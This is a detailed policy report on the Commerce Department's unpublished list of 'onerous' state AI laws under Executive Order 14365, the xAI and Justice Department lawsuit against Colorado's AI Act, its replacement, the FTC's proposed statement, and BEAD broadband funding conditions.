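# The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state AI laws

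## What Commerce was told to list, and what it published

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed several federal agencies to work against state laws on AI. States had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm Multistate.ai that S&P Global reported in March 2026. The order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws and to identify the "onerous" ones, and much of the rest of the order depends on that list.

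The 90 days ran out on 11 March 2026 without a published list. In the latest dated statement, a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (2026) dated 22 June, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology-policy group TechFreedom, wrote that Commerce had "yet to publish" its evaluation. (Jung probably wrote this a little earlier, since the commentary places a bill from 4 June in "last week".) No news report of a published list has surfaced since then, as of early December 2026, though a lack of news coverage is weaker evidence than a statement from the department would be.

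### From evaluation to lawsuit

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text printed in the Federal Register, opens with three complaints about state AI laws: that fifty different regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups; that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models; and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. Section 2 then makes it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework", and the rest of the text uses that policy as its standard.

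Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult four White House officials (the special advisor for AI and crypto, the president's assistants for economic policy and for science and technology, and the White House counsel) and then publish an evaluation that identifies two groups of laws. The first is onerous laws that conflict with the policy in section 2, and a state with such a law loses money. The second is laws that Commerce thinks should be referred to the Justice Department for a possible court challenge. A law can fall into one group or both.

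The challenges are the job of the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department group for which section 3 allowed 30 days. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026, a day early, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the section 2 policy. (A newer Justice Department task force, on which Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, has a different brief: it coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

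Section 3 lists three grounds for such lawsuits: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that it conflicts with existing federal regulations, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The first ground is based on the Constitution's grant to Congress of power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from that grant limits on what a state may do to that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Section 3 does not name the First Amendment, which is prominent in section 4, so a First Amendment claim would have to fall under the third ground.

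The order lets the Task Force challenge any state AI law at odds with the policy, "including, if appropriate" the laws that Commerce identifies, so the Task Force does not have to wait for Commerce. Baker Botts thought the order contemplated that Commerce would identify laws first, and gave this as part of the reason the Task Force had not yet sued anyone. That was a reasonable forecast, but the order does not require that sequence. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado AI Act, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. In August it filed a statement of interest, a brief from a government that is not a party to the case, in xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the August filing invoked the order. Commerce had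 published no list when the department entered the Colorado case, and none is known to have existed by the time of the Minnesota filing.

The order's funding provisions depend more on the list. Section 5 told Commerce to issue a notice, also within 90 days, making states with listed laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband grants "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Every other agency had to review its discretionary grants, whose recipients it can choose, and decide whether it could attach a similar condition. A state would have to either have no AI law that conflicts with the order's policy or sign a binding agreement not to enforce such a law during the grant. This second provision covers listed laws and laws that the Task Force has challenged, but it also extends to others, so an agency could in principle act on it without a list.

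Two independent regulators also had assignments. Under section 6, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The deadline is 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, so the FCC has no deadline until then. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had a fixed 90 days to explain when its statute overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

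### What makes a law onerous

The order contains no definition of "onerous" beyond conflict with a minimally burdensome national framework, and since that framework does not yet exist, the test leaves Commerce a great deal of room. Section 4 does set a floor. "At a minimum", the list must include two kinds of law:

- laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs";
- laws that may compel the developers or deployers of AI to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. (A deployer is a business that uses an AI system, for instance to screen job applicants.)

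Commerce may add other laws to the list. It may also name state laws that promote innovation, an option that has attracted much less attention.

Both criteria are hard to apply. For the first, Commerce would have to determine which of a model's outputs are truthful, and whether a law requires a company to change them or merely gives it a reason to. The second calls for a constitutional judgement. Many statutes compel disclosure, on everything from food labels to company accounts, and most of them are lawful. Commerce would have to decide which AI disclosure laws are unconstitutional, which is ordinarily a question for a court.

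The exemptions in section 8 apply to the federal statute that two White House advisers were to recommend, not to Commerce's list. The recommendation may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined". Sections 3 and 4 have no such exemptions. Commerce might well leave child-safety laws off the list, since including them would fit poorly with the administration's own proposal to Congress, but the order would not prevent it from listing them.

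### Why a listing would not suspend a law

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying in a statute that states may not regulate some matter, or implicitly, where a state law conflicts with a federal one or where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it has left the states no room. Federal agencies can preempt state law through their regulations, but only with powers that Congress has given them.

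The president can direct the Commerce Secretary to write a report but cannot repeal an act of the Colorado legislature by executive order. This order's closing provisions require agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". A listing would have even less force than the order, since it would record only the department's opinion of a law. A company that stopped complying with a listed law could not use the listing as a defence if the state enforced the law against it. For the law to lose its effect, a court would have to block it, the state would have to repeal or suspend it, or Congress would have to override it by statute.

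Challenging state laws in court is slower than preempting them by statute. Jung noted in the Washington Legal Foundation piece that a lawsuit can address only one law at a time and that the challenger must prove the law unconstitutional. In Colorado, the Justice Department could rely on a private company that had already sued, and Jung expected cases it brings alone to be harder. On this account, broad preemption would have to come from Congress. In May 2026, the law firm K&L Gates advised clients in *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) that state obligations, such as Utah's AI disclosure rules and Illinois's laws on biometric data and employment, remained in effect until federal preemption became operational.

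The FTC's assignment is the closest the order comes to a preemption theory based on a statute already in force. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a state law forces a company to make its model give false answers, the company cannot obey it without deceiving customers, so the two laws conflict and the federal one prevails. The FTC published a proposed policy statement along these lines on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported the agency's position that companies which train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may be breaking the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The argument is valid, but it applies only if a state law actually forces a model to give false answers. Also, a policy statement is only the agency's reading of its statute, and a judge can read the statute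 differently.

### The likeliest candidates

The Colorado AI Act is the only state law that the order names, and the order ties it to the truthful-outputs criterion. Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", according to section 1, "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differential treatment of, or impact on, protected groups. The argument is that a model may accurately predict, say, who will repay a loan, but its predictions may disadvantage one protected group more than others. Because the law penalises that difference, the company adjusts the model to reduce it, which makes the predictions less accurate.

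The argument assumes that the original prediction is accurate. But a model can treat groups differently because it is wrong about one of them, and correcting that bias makes the output more accurate. The argument also assumes that the output can be true or false. A forecast of loan repayment arguably can be, but a score that ranks job applicants is closer to a recommendation, and changing a recommendation is not obviously lying. Also, section 4 covers laws that "require" altered outputs, but according to section 1 the law only "may" force false results. Commerce could still have listed the Act, either by taking the broad reading or under the general heading of onerous laws. It could also have tried the disclosure criterion, because the Act required companies to report discrimination by their systems to the state's attorney general.

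The FTC took the broad reading. In its proposal, it warned companies if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with legislation in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Colorado had already repealed its law by then, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Section 4 calls for an evaluation of "existing" state laws, so a list published today could cover Colorado's narrower replacement but probably not the repealed Act that the president had singled out.

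New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are frontier AI laws, which place duties on the developers of the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, groups them with a newer Illinois law and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties govern what a developer publishes and reports rather than how a model answers, so the truthful-outputs criterion seems a poor fit, and the case for listing these laws would have to rest on the other criterion, compelled disclosure.

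The Supreme Court has long allowed governments to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, but it has been much more suspicious of laws that make people voice opinions. A report that a safety incident took place looks like factual disclosure. A published account of how a company judges and plans for catastrophic risk is harder to classify, and a challenger would argue that it forces developers to take a public position on a contested question. The framework duties therefore look more vulnerable to challenge than the incident reports, though neither would be easy to strike down. Not everyone on the political right regards such laws as onerous. In a report for AEI, Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

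In March 2026, S&P Global quoted a commentator who named Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, along with Colorado's law, among the most likely targets. The Illinois act dates from 2008 and governs the collection of biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans, mainly by requiring notice and consent. It does not appear to affect truthful outputs. If Commerce listed it, the reason would probably be the open-ended one that the law is burdensome, which suggests how broadly "onerous" could be read.

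On 19 February 2026, three weeks before the deadline, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, asked Commerce in a letter to consider their own states' laws for the list. In the letter, which Evans's office published, they argued that existing laws of general application already protect consumers from many of the risks of AI, and that adding a patchwork of state rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. They could cite the reservations of Colorado's own governor, Jared Polis, about his state's law. They objected that the breadth of New York's RAISE Act makes the state a "de facto national regulator".

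That last point is an argument about interstate commerce, so it fits one of the grounds for lawsuits in section 3 better than either criterion in section 4. Commerce was free to accept it anyway, because the section 4 criteria are only minimums. There is no public sign of how the department viewed the letter.

### The missed deadline

AI Law Wiki (*News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*) and Intelligibberish (*AI Regulation Tracker*, 2026) wrongly reported that Commerce had published its evaluation on 11 March 2026. On 24 April, the news site Axios (*Trump's missed AI deadlines*) found that agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of the three items due on 11 March: the list, the broadband notice and the FTC's policy statement. K&L Gates still described Commerce's evaluation as incomplete on 26 May, and Jung's commentary followed in June.

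| Duty under the order | Who | Due | Latest dated position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January 2026 | Baker Botts |
| Publish the list | Commerce | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished, June 2026 | Washington Legal Foundation |
| Tie broadband money to the list | Commerce | 11 March 2026 | No such notice, June 2026 | Washington Legal Foundation |
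| Explain when consumer law overrides state AI laws | FTC | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July 2026 | Rozen and Godoy |
| Open a proceeding on a disclosure standard | FCC | 90 days after the list | In limbo, June 2026 | Washington Legal Foundation |

After June the evidence is indirect. On 3 September the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the broadband programme, issued a notice on some of the money that the order had meant to withhold from listed states. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) described the notice in detail, including the internet speeds that would qualify a home for service, but did not mention AI laws. An NTIA spokesperson said later guidance would address other uses of the funds. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that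 a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for that guidance at the end of September. This is what one would expect if Commerce had never produced a list, though it doesn't prove that none existed by then.

Commerce has not publicly explained the delay, and its spokespeople did not respond when Axios asked in April. A White House official promised more progress "in the weeks and months ahead" but did not explain the lack of it so far. Axios attributed the delay to tough assignments and a tight timetable, since the agencies had to devise novel policies that would survive in court. That is plausible for the list in particular, because if Commerce publishes a claim that a state's disclosure law violates the First Amendment, the Justice Department may have to defend it before a judge. Meanwhile, according to Axios, the White House was intervening directly in Republican-led states to change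 AI bills it disliked, which is quicker and requires no published evaluation.

Jung offered another reading, that the administration had changed its strategy and now hoped Congress would act. The timing loosely fits, since the White House released its legislative framework on 20 March, nine days after the list was due. But the order had called for both a list and a legislative proposal, and had justified action against individual state laws as a stopgap until Congress acts. A turn towards Congress might explain why officials lost interest in the list, but not why they thought they could do without the stopgap.

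## Colorado's AI Act: challenged in court without a list

Six weeks after the list was due, the Justice Department joined xAI's existing lawsuit against Colorado over its AI Act, the only state law the order names. Less than three weeks later, Colorado repealed the law, which had never taken effect.

### What the Act required of a hiring system

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a person or are a substantial factor in making one. These were decisions about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

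Suppose a hospital in Denver uses Grok, xAI's language model, to rank applicants for its nursing jobs. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists résumé screening among Grok's uses. Under the Act, xAI would be the developer and the hospital the deployer. The ranking would count as a substantial factor even if a manager made the final choice, because the definition covered any AI-generated content or recommendation about a person that served as a basis for the decision.

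xAI would have had to use "reasonable care" to protect applicants from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in the system's intended and contracted uses. It would also have had to give the hospital documentation of those risks and of its efforts to reduce them, and publish a summary on its website. If it learned that Grok had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers. The hospital, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), a law firm's advisory, would have needed a risk-management policy and a detailed impact assessment. It would also have had to notify applicants before using the system and explain the decision afterwards. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

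The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. If Grok marked an applicant down for being a woman, that would be differential treatment. If it marked down everyone with a gap in their employment history, and this lowered women's rankings more than men's, that would be differential impact. The Act exempted systems whose "sole purpose" was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A hospital could have relied on this exemption if it used Grok only to find more men to invite to apply for nursing jobs, where men are scarce.

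### The suit and the pause

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in the federal district court in Denver on 9 April 2026. It brought six claims: two under the First Amendment, two about interstate commerce, one that the Act was too vague and one under the Equal Protection Clause. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join on xAI's side. Colorado did not oppose the request, and the judge granted it the same day.

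All three parties also asked the court that day to pause the case. In their motion, quoted by StateScoop (2026), Weiser promised not to write rules under the Act until the legislative session ended, and not to enforce it until the rules were finished. The court's order of 27 April, reproduced in *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online case archive, went further. It bars Weiser from enforcing the Act, or any law that replaced it in that session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction (a temporary block while a case proceeds). xAI must request that injunction within 28 days of the final rules. The order's wording does not limit the protection to xAI, although some lawyers said the pause protected only xAI.

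The pause also suspended Colorado's deadline for answering the complaint. As of 16 November 2026 the docket showed no answer, so the state had not replied in court to either of the arguments below. The best published replies come from advocacy groups responding to a later federal proposal.

### Is a ranking of job applicants speech?

xAI's First Amendment argument starts from the choices involved in building a language model. A developer selects the training data, decides which answers to reward and writes the instructions that the model receives with every query. xAI compares this to the work of an editor, and cites Supreme Court decisions that protect the makers of video games and the operators of social media feeds. To lower the risk of discrimination in the hospital's rankings, it argues, it would have to retrain or constrain Grok, and the state would in effect be rewriting its speech.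 It adds that users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers.

xAI also argues that the Act favoured one side of a political dispute, because it penalised some disparities but exempted efforts to increase diversity. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which would require Colorado to prove that the Act was the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. xAI says Colorado could not prove this, because other laws already ban intentional discrimination.

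In comments to the FTC, the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, observed that AI models serve many purposes and that the First Amendment protects only some of them. That distinction could help Colorado a good deal. Grok's answers look like speech when it discusses history, but when it ranks nurses it is helping an employer decide whom to hire, and governments have long regulated hiring. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court remarked that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a regulation of speech even though it may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

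xAI could answer that the hospital and the history student use the same model, so that a change made for one affects the other. But the Act tied the duty of care to intended and contracted uses, and xAI's own complaint cites research on reducing bias by changing a model's instructions, which requires no retraining. xAI could give the hospital's version of Grok different instructions and leave the public chatbot alone. On these facts the speech argument against the duty of care looks weak, though less so where it relies on the exception.

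xAI's separate claim against the Act's disclosure rules is stronger, and it is also the part of the case closest to the order's criterion about compelled disclosure. xAI argues that a report on "algorithmic discrimination" is not the plain factual disclosure that courts usually allow, because the company would have to adopt Colorado's contested definition of discrimination and then judge its own product by it. It cites *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision from the same federal district, as having applied strict scrutiny to compelled statements about a product's risks. Colorado could reply that much of the documentation would go from a seller to a business customer and would describe tests that the seller had run, which is ordinary product information. That reply works better for test results than for the public statement on xAI's website.

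xAI had also sued over a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, reported that a district court had refused a preliminary injunction in that case, *xAI v. Bonta*, and that an appeal was pending on 29 April 2026. Such a refusal leaves open whether the law is valid.

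### The equal protection argument

The Justice Department argued instead that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause in two ways. The clause limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex.

The department's first argument was that the Act compelled discrimination. Because the hospital and xAI could be liable for unintended disparities, they would adjust the rankings by race and sex until the disparities disappeared. In the department's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

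Whether that follows depends on what causes the disparity. If employment gaps don't predict nursing skill, the hospital can have Grok ignore them. Women's rankings then rise, the rankings become more accurate, and the hospital has treated no applicant differently because of sex. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* similarly argues against the FTC that the idea that any attempt to correct bias makes a system less accurate contradicts more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems. The department's argument is stronger when the factor causing the disparity does predict performance, because scoring the groups differently may then be the only way to eliminate the disparity.

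Federal employment law already addresses that case. It has recognised liability for unintended disparate impact since 1971, but an employer can keep a requirement that the job needs. Since Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" impact, the state could have argued that its Act had the same limit. xAI read the Act more broadly, as reaching "raw statistical imbalances". But elsewhere in its complaint, xAI argued that the Act added little because federal statutes and their Colorado counterparts "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas. If so, the department's first argument would threaten those older laws as well as Colorado's AI Act.

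The second argument was that the exception authorised discrimination. This provision was harder for Colorado to defend, because it excused conduct that the Act would otherwise have treated as discriminatory, for a purpose that may be explicitly racial. Still, the exception covered expanding a pool of applicants, not choosing among them. It also removed only the Act's own penalties, so a hospital that rejected nurses because of their race would still have broken federal law. Since the Equal Protection Clause binds governments rather than private employers, the department would have had to show that the state was doing more than declining to punish discrimination. xAI offered an argument for this, calling the exception a safe harbour that rewards developers for building race-conscious systems. Even if a judge had agreed, the court might have struck out only the exception.

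### Why the department did not argue interstate commerce

Both of the department's arguments fall under the order's third ground, the catch-all, rather than the first two, interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations. Cooper and colleagues noted that the department's complaint did not mention the Act's effects on other states, and that its press statement did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force. The statement did echo the order in other ways. In it, Brett Shumate, a Justice Department official, condemned laws that "force AI models to produce false results" (Justice Department, 2026).

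The docket suggests a procedural reason for the choice. The judge let the federal government join under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives it an unconditional right to intervene in an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. That provision does not cover commerce claims. Because xAI had included an equal protection claim, the Justice Department could join within 15 days of the original suit. This route did not require an evaluation by the Commerce Department.

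The interstate commerce argument, which only xAI made, has also become harder to win. It relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, an implied limit on state power. Challengers used to argue that a state law was almost automatically invalid if it had the practical effect of controlling business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped conditions, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, so out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost, but the challenge still failed. The Court treated discrimination against out-of-state business as the doctrine's main concern, and California's ban applied equally to its own farmers.

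Colorado's Act likewise treated developers in Denver and California the same. xAI pointed out that none of the major developers has its headquarters in Colorado, but the pork producers' similar argument failed in *Ross*. xAI relied instead on a footnote in that case, which distinguishes laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere "by those with no connection to the State". The Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so it might have applied if a Coloradan sought a job at a hospital in Kansas. That is a real difficulty, but the Act covered only developers that did business in Colorado, as xAI does, and a court could have barred its use in the Kansas case while still allowing it to apply in Denver.

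xAI's fallback was a balancing test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on that test too, though the justices disagreed about why. To show the burden, xAI quoted the order's complaints about a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes. The order thus had some use in the litigation even without a list, but as a statement of the president's policy it is not proof of what compliance would cost.

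### What replaced the Act

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law repeals and re-enacts the provisions of SB 24-205, with new duties starting on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. It no longer covers legal services, but it does cover employment, so the hospital's ranking system would probably fall under it.

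| | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Separate duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Existing anti-discrimination laws apply to the system |
| What xAI gives the hospital | Documentation that includes discrimination risks and efforts to reduce them | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and instructions |
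| What the hospital prepares | Risk-management policy and impact assessment | Neither, though it must keep compliance records for three years |
| What the hospital tells applicants | Notice beforehand and an explanation of the decision | Notice beforehand and, within 30 days of a rejection, a plain account of the system's role |

A rejected nurse can also request the personal data the system used, correct factual errors and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The exception for diversity no longer has a function because the duty it qualified was removed. Enforcement stays with the attorney general, who until 2030 must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible.

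The lawsuit was still open after the repeal, but paused, as of 16 November 2026, with no ruling on any constitutional question and no motion for an injunction. The most recent docket entries, from October, concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot, as the privacy group EPIC suggested in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. However, the law firm McDermott expected both xAI and the department to challenge the new law, according to *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

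The April order covers any replacement passed in the same session, so it also affects SB 26-189, which became law after xAI sued. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules. If he takes all of that time, xAI's motion will be due by 29 January, and the court will rule after that. The new duties would apply in the meantime, but the attorney general could not penalise anyone for breaking them.

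### How much did federal pressure matter?

Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the Act since it passed. Polis signed it "with reservations", objecting that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, and within weeks he, Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and several other Democrats asked the legislature to delay the Act until January 2027. Weiser called it "really problematic" that August. In a special session that month, legislators considered replacing most of the Act with a lighter transparency law but only delayed its start from February to June 2026. Polis then set up a working group, before Trump signed the order in December.

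The working group published its draft on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued. The draft already dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so that idea cannot have come from the lawsuit. The order came before the draft, and Arnold & Porter says the negotiations took place amid federal pressure. But the draft resembles what legislators had considered the previous August, and Weiser had responded to the order by announcing that he would challenge it if Washington withheld money over the Act. The bill's sponsors credited local work, and Senator James Coleman said the bill reflected "years of work", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

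The lawsuit is more likely to have affected the timing. No legislator had introduced the draft by 9 April. The bill appeared on 1 May, a week after the department joined the suit, and by 12 May it had passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. An earlier attempt had failed, and the prospect of defending the Act against the federal government may have persuaded some of the people who had blocked that attempt. However, legislators had a strong reason to hurry anyway, because the session was about to end and the Act would have taken effect on 30 June. Federal pressure probably made the repeal somewhat more likely to pass in 2026, but it does not seem to have determined the new law's content.

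### The federal proposal of July 2026

Federal objections continued after the repeal. On 1 July, the FTC proposed a policy statement that carries out the order's directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). It appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with comments due by 31 July.

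The FTC used the original Colorado Act as its example of a state law that requires companies to build ideological bias into their models. It knew the Act had been repealed, but argued that the new version, SB 26-189, "poses many of the same concerns". According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC objects that the new law's liability provisions put "pressure" on developers to alter their models' outputs. That is a weak basis for preemption, since the law mostly applies existing discrimination rules. *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

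The FTC also weakened its position when it accepted, in a summary of the proposal (*Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026), that a company may avoid deceiving customers by telling them truthfully that its model pursues aims they would not otherwise expect. If xAI adjusted Grok's rankings to reduce disparities and told the hospital so, it could comply with both Colorado's law and the federal ban on deception, and the conflict that preemption requires would largely disappear. The repealed Act had required developers to give their customers much of that information.

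## Broadband money as pressure on the states

Section 5 of the order told the Commerce Department to cut listed states off from part of the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which provides $42.45 billion in grants to bring high-speed internet to places that lack it. As of early December 2026, no state is known to have lost BEAD money over an AI law. But about $21 billion was left over after states planned their networks, and at the end of September they were still waiting to hear how they could use most of it.

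### Where the $21 billion came from

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law, and in June 2023 NTIA divided the money among 56 states and territories. Each was to spend its share first on building networks, or "deployment". It could spend the rest, which officials call non-deployment funds, on related purposes such as job training, telehealth, digital literacy and cybersecurity.

The amount of leftover money grew after June 2025, when the Trump administration rewrote the programme's rules. In NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), the agency blamed "non-statutory burdens and red tape" for the programme's failure to start any construction. It removed requirements on labour, climate change and low-cost service plans, among others, according to the Congressional Record (2025). It also dropped the earlier preference for fibre-optic cable and made every state run a new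 round of bidding and choose the cheapest bids, according to StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use ‘nondeployment’ BEAD funds* (2026). Connecting a remote farmhouse by satellite usually costs much less than laying cable to it, so many of the new plans were cheaper than the old ones. NTIA also withdrew its approval of the states' plans for the leftover money and promised new guidance.

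California's share was $1.86 billion. NTIA approved a $1.42 billion plan for the state that, according to Fierce Network (2026), relies on satellites for 27% of locations. California could lose the remaining amount, about $440 million, under section 5 if Commerce listed one of the state's AI laws, such as SB 53, but this part of the order does not threaten the $1.42 billion for construction.

### A condition that depends on the list

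Under section 5(a), a state loses its non-deployment funds if it has onerous laws "identified pursuant to section 4", so no state is ineligible until Commerce identifies some laws. NTIA could have issued a notice in March saying that listed states would get nothing, but it could not have applied that notice to any state. Section 5(a) also does not let NTIA decide for itself which laws are onerous.

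NTIA may also withhold money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". If the BEAD statute does not allow NTIA to refuse a state money because of its AI laws, NTIA cannot withhold any for that reason under this wording.

Section 5(b), which covers other agencies' discretionary grants, does not have this problem and could involve far more money. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) put federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. But each grant has its own statute, and Bullock expected that agencies could not withhold most of them over AI laws. The order set no deadline for agencies to review their grants.

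### The guidance that kept slipping

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee on 10 February 2026 that returning the leftover BEAD money to the Treasury "is not the plan", and promised to follow the statute exactly. That was more reassuring for the states as a group than for any one state, because the statute gives money that one state fails to use to other states with approved plans. If Commerce treated money that a listed state was barred from spending as unused, it could have kept the $21 billion out of the Treasury and still moved California's $440 million to other states.

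On 6 March, five days before the deadline, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, postponed the guidance. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that the delay covered both how states could spend the money and which states might be ineligible for it. Roth said the agency needed time to review the comments, which included 188 written submissions. The ideas she mentioned, such as better permitting and public-safety communications, had nothing to do with AI laws. On 22 April, Lutnick told senators that the department hoped to finish the guidance within two months.

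Roth told a House subcommittee on 30 June that there was a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI but that "no final decision" had been made on the AI notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She promised guidance on the money "this summer" and said that NTIA would comply with the law. Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

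NTIA published a notice on 3 September, but it dealt mainly with construction. NTIA told states to hold another round of bidding for homes and businesses that still lack service and were not eligible in the previous round. A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that this was the guidance Roth had promised for the summer. Other uses of the money would have to wait until NTIA had a better idea of what the new round would cost.

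The notice probably contains no AI condition, since Broadband Breakfast, whose headline about the March delay mentioned state AI laws, did not report one. JSI's *NTIA Directs States to Conduct BEAD True-Up* (2026), a telecoms consultancy's summary, says that each state will run its own version of the process, which also suggests that NTIA excluded no state over its AI laws. The notice could still mention AI in passing.

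The new round could take 277 days. States have up to 97 days to settle which locations are eligible and another 90 for bidding, and NTIA then has 90 to review the results. Counted from 3 September, that period ends on 7 June 2027. The round could end later, because a state's process starts only when NTIA sends it a list of locations, and several state officials told Broadband Breakfast that they had not yet received theirs. NTIA could issue the remaining guidance before the round ends, since it should have a fair idea of the cost once the bids are in, around March 2027 on the same count.

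The new round also reduces the amount that Commerce could withhold from listed states. Michael Santorelli, who heads a communications policy institute at New York Law School, estimated that the round could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, which would leave between $11.7 billion and $15.4 billion for other uses. The bipartisan group of senators was still asking about that remaining money at the end of September.

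### Could NTIA lawfully refuse the money?

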